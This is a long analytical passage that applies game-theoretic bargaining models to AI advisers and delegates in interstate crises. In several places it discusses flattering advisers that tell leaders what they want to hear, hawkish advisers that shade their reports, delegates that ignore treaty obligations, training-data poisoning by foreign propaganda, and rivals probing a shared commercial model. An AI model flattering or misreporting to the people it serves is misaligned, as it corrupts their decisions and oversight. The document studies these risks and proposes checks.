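An earlier version of the model, in Biran, Ma and Tauman's *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (2019), shows why. A weak state that expects the strong state to detect a bomb rarely builds one. The strong state knows this, so if its intelligence is in fact poor, it distrusts a report of a bomb and does not attack. A weak state that expects to go undetected often builds a bomb. The strong state then attacks on any report of a bomb, and if its intelligence is poor enough,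 it attacks even after a report that there is none.

In this version, the weak state can also jam the intelligence, but this leaves the weak state worse off. The strong state attacks more readily when the jamming works better, and the weak state would gain if it could credibly promise not to jam. This result depends on the strong state knowing how well the jamming works.

If these models are a good guide, a government with an accurate AI adviser should want its rivals to know how accurate the adviser is. The government may find that hard to prove without exposing the adviser's sources, and verified disclosure of secrets raises problems discussed later. The experiments are needed to test whether officials respond to a rival's AI as the models predict.

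Good intelligence can discourage arming as well as encourage it. Biran and colleagues describe a model by Debs and Monteiro (2014) in which a state that expects its rival to detect a weapons programme does not start one, because the rival would attack first. A rival with poorer intelligence may attack a state that has no programme, which is how Debs and Monteiro explain the American invasion of Iraq. In the adviser example, by contrast, a weak B gains by arming because A does not attack in response. Whether better advice leads the other side to arm therefore depends partly on whether that side can finish arming before its rival acts.

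### When the other side studies itself

B could also use an AI adviser to learn about its own forces. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to learn its own strength before it receives an offer. The other side doesn't see whether it has done so. In the model, war is most likely when learning this is moderately expensive.

Suppose B's chance of winning a war could be anything from 0.25 to 0.55, neither side knows which, and each would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. If B would have to give up more than 0.0375 of that value to learn its chance, it chooses not to. Both sides are then equally ignorant. A offers B 0.3, which is what B expects from war on average, and B accepts, so there is no war.

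Just below that price, B usually finds out, and the chance of war jumps to about 43 per cent, because B refuses an offer meant for an average opponent if it learns that it is strong. If the price falls below about 0.017, B always finds out. A then expects an informed opponent and raises its offer to 0.35, which lowers the chance of war to 33 per cent. In this case, AI that made military self-assessment slightly cheaper could make war more likely than AI that made it almost free, though either would carry a higher risk of war than leaving both sides ignorant.

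### Advisers that draw on the same evidence

If both governments' advisers studied the same satellite images, trade figures and records of past battles, we might expect the governments' beliefs to converge. Tchaouchev's (2025) study of fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery, cited by Gibilisco and colleagues, provides some support for this. It found that uncertainty about cannons fuelled conflict at first, but later battles showed what cannons could do, which aligned states' beliefs and reduced conflict.

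Shared evidence about who would win should help in the same way, since it makes it less likely that both sides are too optimistic. This holds even if the advisers are wrong, as long as they agree. If both put A's chance of winning at 0.8 when it is really 0.6, A gets a better deal than its real chance justifies, but the two states can still find a split that both think is better than war.

Shared evidence helps much less when A is uncertain about B's willingness to bear the costs of war. Suppose A's adviser wrongly reports that B is weak, and B's adviser reports the same thing from the same public record. B knows that it is tough and ignores the report, but A still demands 0.9 and they fight. With q at 0.6, the chance of war is still 12 per cent. Even if B can read A's estimate, it still needs a way to correct it.

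Governments also have secret evidence, and they would probably give it to their own advisers. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026) doubts that competing AI systems will agree even within one government. He thinks surprise would become more likely if they did, presumably because nobody would argue for a possibility that all the systems had missed. Two governments that share a supplier could have the same problem. Their advisers may agree because they have the same gaps, and their agreement would then be poor evidence that either is right.

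### Can an adviser be this accurate in a crisis?

These models assume that A has an accurate adviser and knows how accurate it is. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, give good reasons to doubt this. They define prediction as filling in missing information from the data available, and judgement as deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable because they are used together with prediction, but both may be lacking in war.

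Their earlier essay *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) sorts military tasks by these two requirements. Machines do best where data are plentiful and goals are settled, as in logistics. Where goals are settled but data are sparse, automation is risky because, for example, a weapon may fire on the wrong target. Intelligence and planning often have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so people and machines should work together. Strategy and command have sparse data and require difficult judgements, which gives people the advantage. Deciding how much to demand from a rival in a crisis belongs with strategy and command, even if some of the intelligence work behind the decision falls into another category.

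Wars are too rare for A to check whether its adviser really is right 80 per cent of the time. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, notes that their rarity also leaves AI with few opportunities for training. If A believes the figure is 80 per cent when it is actually 60 per cent, and q is 0.6, the chance of war is 24 per cent and A's expected payoff is 0.70. Without an adviser, A would have had the same payoff and no risk of war.

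Past cases can also mislead. In 1962 the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, since it had never done so before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake. He adds that politics is harder to forecast than the weather, because governments react to one another, while the weather does not react to how people prepare for it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect rivals to exploit this by corrupting the data or by changing the problem once a system has become good at solving it.

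Judgement matters even if the predictions are perfect, because the same report can justify different demands depending on how A values its own dead, which data about B cannot determine. When q is 0.6, a report of "weak" leaves A with a 27 per cent chance of facing a tough B. If A's leaders think war would cost them 0.1, they should demand 0.9. If they think it would cost them 0.5, war is worth only 0.1 to them, and they should demand 0.7.

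How an adviser presents its conclusions therefore matters. *Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, 2026) recommends systems that show uncertainty and encourage critical inquiry, and argues that replacing military judgement with faster computation will not produce an advantage. A cautious leader can see that the risk is too high if the adviser gives the figure of 27 per cent, but not if it only says "weak".

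CSIS argues that writers who predict accidental escalation often discount the calming effect of better information, and that algorithms should support deterrence as far as they reduce uncertainty. It also argues that because wars are rare, a system that learned from past crises would tend to predict a low chance of war in a new one.

That tendency makes a false alarm less likely when the adviser is interpreting a rival's extra surveillance flights. It is more worrying when A wants to know whether B will give way. A system that has learned that most crises end without war may predict that B will probably back down, and that prediction leads A to demand 0.9.

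The optimists' best evidence comes from reconnaissance satellites. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) compared the spread of these satellites with disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. They write in a summary for the Lowy Institute that satellites appear to have made the world more peaceful, because it is harder to launch a surprise attack on a country that is watching from space. AI that finds troop movements in satellite images more quickly could plausibly extend this benefit. But satellites are mainly used to observe forces, and they reduce the advantage of striking first. A's adviser has to estimate the smallest share a government would accept before it fought, which satellites do not reveal.

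## Models of biased advisers

The adviser that was right 80 per cent of the time made mistakes in both directions, sometimes calling a tough rival weak and sometimes calling a weak one tough. A biased adviser errs mostly in one direction. It may get its estimates wrong, for instance by overstating its own side's chance of winning a war, or it may estimate correctly but rank the options by goals that its principal does not share. Better data can correct the estimates but will not change the goals, so the two faults need different remedies.

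### Two advisers that overstate their own side's chances

In the running example, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war costs each side 0.1. Suppose each government's adviser overstates its own side's chance of winning by d. A then puts its chance at 0.6 + d and wants at least 0.5 + d of the prize. B puts its chance at 0.4 + d and wants at least 0.3 + d. Together they want at least 0.8 + 2d of a prize worth 1, so no deal satisfies both once d exceeds 0.1.

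| Overstatement by each adviser | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Shares for A that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 only |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.45 | None |

Neither adviser has to be very wrong. In the last row, A's adviser reports a 75 per cent chance of victory instead of 60, and B's reports 55 instead of 40. Political scientists call this mutual optimism.

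A shared supplier would not bring two governments' estimates closer together if its model flatters whoever is asking. Advisers that study the same evidence should narrow the gap, but a flattering model could put state A's chance of winning at 75 per cent when A's ministry asks and at only 45 per cent when B's ministry asks.

### Would the two governments learn from their disagreement?

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that rational governments would not fight for this reason, because each would learn from the other's willingness to fight. They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

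Alice might plan to play with a 4 or more, since a 4 beats three of the six numbers Bob could have rolled. Bob reasons the same way, so if he plays, her 4 can at best tie. Both therefore need at least a 5. But then a 5 can at best tie too, which leaves only a 6. Two sixes tie and both players lose the fee, so nobody ever plays.

When governments bargain, secret reports about troops or allies take the place of the dice. If A's adviser gives A a 75 per cent chance of winning and B is still ready to fight, A should suspect that B knows something A does not. Fey and Ramsay proved that if two governments start from the same beliefs and differ only in their private information, war cannot happen in equilibrium, where each side's choice is best given the other's. The proof also assumes that war requires both sides to stand firm, and that either can choose a negotiated settlement until the last moment.

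In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar replied that the last assumption lets a state impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. They showed that if a state content with the status quo had a hotline that let it stop any attack by making another offer, it would never concede anything. It would repeat unacceptable offers forever, and its opponent could do nothing about it.

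In Slantchev and Tarar's account, optimism leads to war through the same gamble that A takes when it demands 0.9, except that the uncertainty is about the opponent's strength. Fey and Ramsay had objected that the side making the offer would want to withdraw it as soon as the other refused. Slantchev and Tarar answer that it need not want to if the opponent could be one of three types. Suppose the opponent's chance of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, with probabilities of about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. If the opponent refuses the first offer, only the weakest type is ruled out, and the other side's best second offer is one that the strongest type would still refuse.

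In a further draft, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) objected that this account uses "optimism" in two senses. The strong opponent is optimistic about a war, while the side making the offer is optimistic that the other will accept it. They also dropped the assumption that both sides must agree to fight, and found that war could then happen when only one side was optimistic, and sometimes when neither was. They compared this to an office shared by two students. The light is on when both are in, but also when only one is, so the presence of both cannot explain why the light is on.

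Much of this dispute is about what to call A's gamble. The 2011 result is more useful to a government with an AI adviser, because it means that a rival's good judgement does not protect a government from its own overconfidence. In the running example, a single adviser that overstates its side's chance of winning by more than 0.2 eliminates the bargaining range, even if the other government's estimate is perfect.

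*Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs 2020) defends mutual optimism as a rational explanation for war because an enemy's motives are hard to infer. This seems right, since Alice knows exactly why Bob would agree to play, but state A may not know whether state B refused an offer because it is strong, because it is bluffing, or because its leader fears a coup.

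### Advice that leaders want to hear

Whether a flattering AI adviser can cause a war therefore depends on whether the leader it advises can still learn from the other side's behaviour. Fey and Ramsay extended their proof to leaders who ignore bad news or miss what the absence of news implies. These leaders still avoid war under the proof's other assumptions, provided they never rule out the truth. An adviser can overturn the result by convincing a leader of something false, but not by leaving out unwelcome reports. War also becomes possible if the governments start with different beliefs that no private information explains.

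Suppose A's system reports a 75 per cent chance of victory whatever the evidence. If A's leader knows this, the report is useless but harmless. If the leader instead believes the report, A insists on at least 0.65. When B refuses, the leader asks the system what the refusal means. An honest adviser would lower its estimate, but a system trained to please its user may answer that B is bluffing, which leaves the leader as confident as before. The system's flattery has then distorted both the first estimate and the leader's reading of the refusal, which should have corrected that estimate.

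Officials can check for this bias with two questions. They can ask the system for A's chance of winning and then, in a separate session and writing as if from B's foreign ministry, ask for B's chance. The two answers should add up to 1. If they are 0.75 and 0.55, the total is 1.3, so the system has overstated at least one side's chance. The check will not catch a mistake that both answers share, such as an outdated count of B's missiles.

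### Advisers and leaders who value war differently

An adviser can also give perfect estimates and still recommend the wrong course because it values the outcomes differently. Economists have studied this problem in leaders. Jackson and Morelli (2006), in *Political Bias and War*, compare what a country's decision-maker stands to gain from a war with what that person has at risk, and then compare this ratio with the ratio for the country as a whole. We can write the bias as

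b = (leader's share of the gains) ÷ (leader's share of what is at risk).

A leader who would receive 20 per cent of the gains and bear 10 per cent of the losses has a bias of 2, and an unbiased leader has a bias of 1. Jackson and Morelli found that if neither leader is biased and the two countries can enforce agreements, one country can always prevent war by making a payment that it prefers to fighting. If either leader is biased, there may be no such payment.

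In a simplified version applied to the running example, A's leader values victory at b instead of 1 but values a peaceful share as the country does, so war is worth 0.6b − 0.1 to the leader. B will concede at most 0.7, so no deal is possible if b exceeds 4/3. A leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias b below 1. If b is 0.5, war is worth only 0.2 to the leader, who would accept a share that small even though the country could expect 0.5 from fighting.

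An AI system receives no share of the spoils of war, but if it gives victory too much weight, it will rank the outcomes as a biased leader would and advise against the deals that leader would reject. The adviser does not make the decision, however, so a hawkish ranking does little harm if the leader can see the estimates and weigh the outcomes independently. The danger is greater when the leader depends on the adviser for the facts.

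*War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021, preliminary draft) models this danger with an intelligence agency that knows how strong its country is and a leader who does not. Suppose A's forces would win with probability 0.8 if they are strong, 0.5 if they are middling and 0 if they are hopeless. B knows which it is, an unrealistic assumption that Davis makes to isolate the agency's effect. If war would cost each side 0.1, B would concede 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1 respectively.

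If the agency values victory at 1.5, a war with middling forces is worth 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.65 to it, more than the 0.6 that A could get peacefully. The agency therefore reports "strong" when forces are middling as well as when they are strong, so that the leader demands 0.9 and B refuses if they are middling. It reports hopeless forces truthfully because it does not want to fight a war it would lose.

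The leader knows that the agency is hawkish, but can conclude from a report of "strong" only that the forces are not hopeless. If strong and middling forces are equally likely, demanding 0.9 has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, more than the 0.6 the leader could get safely. The leader therefore demands 0.9, and half of these crises end in war. An agency that shared the leader's values would have reported honestly, and there would have been no war. Davis suggests, speculatively, that Donald Trump may have had a strategic reason to ignore intelligence briefings in his first term, since many of his advisers did not share his aims.

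In Davis's model, the intelligence agency shades its reports because it foresees what the leader will do with them. An AI adviser may exaggerate because of how a company trained it, but this makes little difference to the leader, who faces the same risk whenever "strong" could also mean "middling". The leader does have more ways to check an AI adviser. A ministry can give the same files to a second system, or test the first on a thousand invented files for which it knows the right answer, which no intelligence agency would agree to. Even so, a system that reports accurately on invented crises might not do so in a real one.

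### When a biased adviser is worth hearing

Calvert (1985) showed that a leader can gain more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one, because advice that goes against the adviser's known bias is especially informative. Suppose again that A cannot tell whether B is tough or weak and must demand either 0.7, which both types accept, or 0.9, which only a weak B accepts. A puts the chance that B is tough at 10 per cent, so it plans to demand 0.9.

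A neutral adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time is useless here, because a report of "tough" raises the probability that B is tough to only 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, and A still demands 0.9. A hawkish adviser that always calls a weak B weak, but also calls a tough B weak half the time, is useful. When it reports "tough", A can be certain that B is tough and demands 0.7, which lowers the overall chance of war from 10 to 5 per cent.

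The direction of the bias also matters a great deal for peace, even when it makes no difference to the principal. Suppose the probability of a tough B is 0.4, and compare three advisers that are each right 80 per cent of the time overall:

| Adviser | Mistakes it makes | A's expected payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Misjudges one in five of each type | 0.78 | 8% |
| Hawkish | Calls half of tough rivals weak | 0.78 | 20% |
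| Cautious | Calls a third of weak rivals tough | 0.78 | 0% |

A does equally well with any of the three advisers, because it loses 0.2 from either an unnecessary war or an unnecessarily modest demand. If A chose its adviser by results alone, it would have no reason to avoid the hawkish one. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a government that tests AI advisers only for overall accuracy could easily buy the most dangerous of the three.

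Calvert's result applies to AI advisers better than most such results do, because it requires only that the leader know which way the adviser leans and by how much. Researchers have begun to measure how readily language models escalate simulated crises, as described later, and a leader could in principle use these measurements to decide how far to discount a model's advice. But a supplier can change a model's leanings with an update, and a leader who still discounts the model's advice as hawkish will misread it if the model has become neutral.

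### Envoys who sympathise with the other side

An envoy's bias can also make a state more credible to its rival. Lindsey (2023) argues in *Delegated Diplomacy* that states tend to appoint ambassadors who sympathise with the host country, because the hosts will trust these ambassadors when they would not trust the government that sent them. Malis (2021) also treats an envoy's sympathy for the other side as a source of credibility.

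In the running example, a weak B wants A to think it is tough. If B's envoy persuades A of this, A demands 0.7 instead of 0.9, which shifts 0.2 from A to B. An envoy who cares only about B will therefore say "tough" in every case, and A will ignore the claim. An envoy who cares slightly more about A's share than B's has no reason to lie. When this envoy reports that B is tough and will fight, A can believe the warning and make the smaller demand.

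This result depends heavily on the envoy being a person. An ambassador develops sympathies over years of living in a country, and the hosts know the ambassador well enough to judge them. The ambassador also has a reputation to lose, and cannot easily change those sympathies on instructions from home. B's government could rewrite an AI envoy's instructions in an afternoon, and A knows this. However friendly the system seems, A has no reason to believe that it would refuse to lie for B. An AI envoy could be credible in this way only if A could inspect it, or if someone both states trusted controlled it.

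Human sympathy has a cost too, since an ambassador who cares about the host country may concede too much to it.

### When both states delegate

If both states let AI systems negotiate or act for them, the result depends on how faithfully each system serves its own government and how the systems behave towards each other. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) separate these two problems in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each principal hands its choices to one agent. One set of payoffs represents the agents' goals in the game they play against each other, and a second set measures what their choices are worth to the principals. The principals' welfare is their average payoff.

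Welfare can fall because of a failure of control, in which an agent does not serve its principal, or a failure of cooperation, in which the agents serve their principals but do badly together. Control can fail because an agent pursues the wrong goal or pursues the right one incompetently. Cooperation can fail because the agents have incompatible goals or lack the means, such as communication or binding promises, to reach an outcome that both prefer.

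Suppose A's and B's systems can each wait or mobilise. If both wait, the states settle at 0.6 for A. If only one mobilises, its state can attack first, and the other state concedes more to avoid an attack. If both mobilise, the states fight. The last two columns show what happens if a treaty imposes a penalty of 0.2 on any state that mobilises.

| A's system | B's system | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's payoff with penalty | B's payoff with penalty |
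|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mobilises | Waits | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Waits | Mobilises | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Mobilises | Mobilises | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Without the penalty, mobilising is better for each state whatever the other does. Two perfectly loyal and competent systems therefore mobilise, and the states fight. Their average payoff is 0.4 when it could have been 0.5. This is purely a failure of cooperation, so making the systems more loyal would not help.

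With the penalty, waiting is better for each state whatever the other does, so loyal systems keep the peace. But suppose A's system ignores the penalty, perhaps because its developers never included treaty obligations in its goals. A's system mobilises, and B's system does best by waiting. A gets 0.55 instead of 0.6, and B gets 0.25 instead of 0.4. The average is again 0.4, but the cause is now a failure of control, which A could correct by fixing its system.

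States can even do better with disloyal systems than with loyal ones. In the game without a penalty, loyal systems lead to war, so both states would gain if both systems were too cautious ever to mobilise. But A would then be tempted to install a loyal system and get 0.75. Governments may also deliberately choose a hawkish delegate to extract concessions, which the models of commitment cover.

Sourbut and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much welfare the principals lose compared with their best possible outcome. The limit adds up the agents' misalignment with their principals, the agents' mistakes, and their failure to cooperate. A further term covers agents that weight the two principals' interests differently than the welfare measure does. In the game without a penalty, the whole loss of 0.1 comes from the failure to cooperate. They also showed that principals can lose almost all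 the available welfare even with perfect control, and that in some games very small mistakes by the agents are enough to ruin the outcome.

They tested the limits on randomly generated games, the simplest of which had about ten possible outcomes each. Welfare rose with each kind of alignment and ability. Alignment mattered more than ability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. Alignment was also far easier to estimate from limited observations than ability. However, they assumed that an observer sees the principals' payoffs, and a government would struggle to see a rival's payoffs in a crisis.

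The model also assumes that principals take no actions of their own. It fits systems that negotiate or act much better than it fits advisers that only recommend, because a leader who remembers the treaty can overrule a recommendation to mobilise.

### Bias planted from outside

A foreign government can also bias an adviser, sometimes without trying to. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, cite research by Hannah Waight and co-authors in *Nature*, which found that state-controlled media influence the text available for training language models. The models gave answers more favourable to the governments of countries with tight control of the press, such as Russia and China, when asked in those countries' languages. The research did not study strategic decisions, as League and Dawson note, but it shows that a ministry could get different answers about a rival depending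 on whether its analysts type in English or Russian.

The effect of propaganda on bargaining depends on which side believes it, and a government that fills the internet with praise for its own army may mislead itself more than its enemy. Suppose B's media exaggerate the strength of B's army, and A's adviser therefore estimates A's chance of winning at 0.5 instead of 0.6. A then asks for less, which suits B and keeps the peace. But B's own adviser has probably absorbed the same claims. Suppose it estimates B's chance at 0.65 instead of 0.4, while A's estimate stays correct. If each side would lose 0.1 of the value in dispute by fighting, B wants at least 0.55 of it and A wants at least 0.5, so no deal can satisfy both.

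Other governments do this deliberately. Schneier's warning about Russia, mentioned earlier, concerned data poisoning, which means planting material in a system's training data to change its output. Observers have seen attempts to influence AI answers by flooding the internet with state propaganda, according to the Harvard Gazette's report of the panel where he spoke. At the same event, Carmem Domingues, a former White House adviser on AI policy, suggested that a foreign adversary could buy advertising from an American AI company, and that the effect on the model's answers would probably stay hidden.

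A rival that corrupts A's adviser would usually want A to be timid rather than aggressive. Suppose B is tough with probability 0.4 and makes A's adviser always report "tough". If A trusts the report, A demands 0.7, a weak B keeps an extra 0.2, and there is no war. A third state that wanted A and B to fight would make the adviser report "weak" instead.

Suspicion of tampering can do more damage than the tampering. With an honest adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time, the chance of war in this case is 8 per cent. If A believes, rightly or wrongly, that someone has hacked the adviser, it ignores the reports and demands 0.9, and the chance of war rises to 40 per cent. A weak B therefore has an interest in A trusting A's adviser, and a stronger interest if B controls what the adviser reports.

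Planted bias is hard to detect by testing. League and Dawson compare running one model a thousand times to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. They recommend comparing models from different companies, varying the instructions, and checking the results against something outside the models. These checks may still miss propaganda that every company has collected from the internet.

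A rival may be able to exploit an AI adviser without tampering with it. League and Dawson point out that knowing which models an adversary uses could help to predict its decisions. If A's ministry relies on a commercial model, B can subscribe to the same one, pose as A to test draft offers on it, and send the offer that concedes the least among those the model recommends accepting.

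## Models of delegation as commitment

State A would have more reason to believe the threats and promises of state B's AI envoy if B's officials gave up the power to rewrite the envoy's instructions. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. Political scientists call this hand-tying, and it can make both threats and promises believable.

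### Threats that nobody can withdraw

In the running example, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Suppose the two states would normally settle at 0.6 for A. A hands the negotiation to an AI delegate that refuses anything below 0.65, and B can see that A's officials cannot overrule it. B can keep 0.35 or fight for an expected 0.3, so it concedes, and A gains 0.05 without becoming stronger.

B could do the same with a delegate that refuses anything below 0.45, and A would concede for the same reason. But if both states do this, their delegates together demand 1.10 of a prize worth 1, and war is certain.

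| | B negotiates freely | B's delegate refuses less than 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| A negotiates freely | A 0.6, B 0.4 | A 0.55, B 0.45 |
| A's delegate refuses less than 0.65 | A 0.65, B 0.35 | War: A 0.5, B 0.3 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each state would like to be the only one with a rigid delegate, but would rather give way than fight if the other already has one. If they choose at the same time, in one equilibrium each appoints a rigid delegate half the time. They then fight in a quarter of their disputes, and A's expected payoff is 0.575 and B's is 0.375, both lower than if rigid delegates did not exist.

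### Hawkish goals and secret mandates

A state can also commit itself by choosing a delegate whose goals differ from its own in order to change what the other side does. This is called strategic delegation. Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied it in firms whose owners pay managers partly for sales. A manager with this incentive produces more, and a rival that knows about the incentive produces less. When both firms do this, they produce so much that both earn less. If the firms compete on price instead, the owners prefer less aggressive managers and both firms earn more, so strategic delegation does not always make rivals more aggressive.

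In the running example, A might choose a delegate that ignores the cost of war and therefore insists on at least 0.6. If B does the same, its delegate insists on at least 0.4, and the only deal both delegates will accept gives A 0.6. The two states gain nothing from their hawkish delegates, and they fight if either delegate is slightly more hawkish.

Whether delegation works as a commitment depends on what the other side can see. Katz (1991) showed that in many games a secret contract with a delegate does not commit the side that signs it. Suppose B must make an offer without seeing the mandate of A's delegate. The mandate cannot change the offer, so A does best with a delegate that accepts anything above 0.5. B can work this out and offers no more than it would have offered A itself. A may announce that its delegate has a minimum of 0.65, but B has no reason to believe it, because A would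 announce the same thing if there were no minimum.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Hand-tying is harder when the threat is nuclear war, because no sane leader would want to be bound to start one over a small part of the prize. Schelling's answer was the threat that leaves something to chance, in which a state raises the risk of a war that neither side would choose. Suppose each side would lose 5 in a nuclear war, five times the value of the whole prize. B would never choose to start one to gain 0.04. But if B relies on an automated system that has a 1 per cent chance of starting the war by mistake while the dispute lasts, A faces an expected loss of about 0.05 and would rather concede the 0.04. If A refuses, both sides run this risk.

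James Johnson's *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023) applies this theory to automated retaliation, which Schelling imagined as a "little black box". An enemy who knows that the box will respond to an attack has less reason to test its owner's resolve. Leaders also lose less face by backing away from a danger that neither of them controls. But nobody can stop the box once it is running, and hackers or false sensor readings could set it off. Johnson concludes that these risks outweigh any advantage in bargaining, though he notes that his argument is mostly deductive because there is so little evidence about nuclear escalation. A later section describes survey evidence on whether people find automated nuclear threats more credible.

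The closest real case is the Soviet "dead hand", also called Perimeter. According to most accounts cited in Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the system would respond to signs of a nuclear attack by trying to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. On this description, it was meant to guarantee retaliation after the leaders were dead, a much narrower commitment than using a machine to win concessions by making war more likely.

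### Commitment races

If A appoints a rigid delegate first and B sees it, B's best response is to negotiate freely and accept 0.35. Each state therefore wants to commit before the other. In the Alignment Forum post *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could get caught in such a race. An agent that cares only about future consequences will give in to a credible threat, and will make one whenever it expects the victim to give in. It therefore gains by committing early, before it has learned much about the other side or thought hard about what to commit to.

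Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that decide to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the running example, both rules give A 0.6, so the systems would agree.

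Now suppose A's constitution forbids A to give up more than 0.4 of the prize without a war. B can then gain at most 0.1 over what it would get from war, while A can still gain up to 0.2. The Nash rule still gives A 0.6, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side two thirds of its best possible gain, so A gets about 0.63. If A's system refuses anything below 0.63 and B's refuses to concede more than 0.6, the states fight, although each system was only meant to resist unfair treatment.

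One objection is that any system clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early discourages the careful thought needed to foresee it. A second objection is that costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas software might do so by changing its code, and that an AI system may have less of a reputation to protect. He is not certain that the problem is serious.

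A later post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), claimed that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could avoid such races. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hoped that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments, such as the 0.10 in the example above, from ending in disaster. Others have suggested a required delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that both sides can withdraw, but this could start a new race over who withdraws last.

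Governments seem less prone to such races than the systems in these posts. They deal with the same neighbours for decades, and Horowitz notes that leaders usually want to avoid tying their hands over escalation so that they can control what happens next. This is a good reason to doubt that many governments would deliberately appoint a delegate they could not overrule. It applies less to an automated system that officials set up for another purpose, such as air defence, without thinking of it as a bargaining commitment.

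### A promise from a state that is growing stronger

Hand-tying can also prevent a war by making a promise believable. Powell's model of commitment problems shows why a state may need to tie its hands when its power is growing.

Suppose the prize, such as an oil field, yields an income of 1 in every period. Each state values income in the next period at 0.9 of income now, so the prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The winner of a war keeps the prize forever, and war costs each side 1. A would win with probability 0.6 now, but 0.9 from the next period on.

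If B fights now, it expects a payoff of 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. If it waits, its expected payoff from war falls to 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so A can demand the whole prize from then on. In the current period, A can give B at most everything the prize yields, which is 1. B gets 3 from fighting and at most 1 from peace, so it fights.

This assumes that A can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand once it is strong. Suppose instead that B were the better negotiator and could leave A with only what war would give it, 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. B would then keep 2, worth 1.8 now, for a total of 2.8, and would still fight.

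| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 5 | 3 |
| Peace without a binding promise | 9 | 1 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 0.3 a period | 7 | 3 |

A binding promise to give B 0.3 in every period would be worth 3 to B, just enough to match war, and a slightly larger one would make B prefer peace. A would keep about 7, more than the 5 it expects from war. But once A is strong, it can get 10 by breaking the promise and demanding everything. B knows this from the start, so it has no reason to believe a promise that isn't binding. Both sides already know all the facts, so better estimates from an AI adviser would not help.

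The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rose by 0.03 a period until it reached 0.9, A could always offer B enough in the current period to make waiting worthwhile, and there would be no war. With a single jump, B fights if it expects A's chance to rise above about 0.68. In this model, a technology that strengthens a state within a year or two is therefore more dangerous than one that does so over a generation.

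An AI system could in principle keep A's promise by giving B its 0.3 in every period, as long as A's officials could not switch it off. But they would have to remain unable to switch it off after A has become much stronger, which is when they would most want to.

### Reassuring rivals who fear AI-driven dominance

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to a scenario in which the United States is the first country to have AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Its rivals might then fear that it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way indefinitely on everything that matters to it. Such an advantage may be technically impossible, but a rival might still attack because it expected the United States to gain one. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten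 their survival.

The hardest part is that the promise has to hold in a world very different from today's. A penalty that looks large now may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Leaders and their aims may change too, so a rival that trusts the current president may still fear the next one.

In the oil field example, A gains 3 by breaking its promise once it is strong, so only a penalty of at least 3 would stop it. Patell and Guest likewise find in a formal model that restraint is credible if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from dominating the rival. Damage to the United States' reputation would probably be too small a penalty, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might be too weak to punish it.

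Spending money up front to show goodwill does not work either. A peaceful A might spend 1 on a gesture, but an aggressive A would spend the same to avoid being attacked before it is strong. The money is gone whether or not A keeps its promise, so A still gains 3 by breaking it later.

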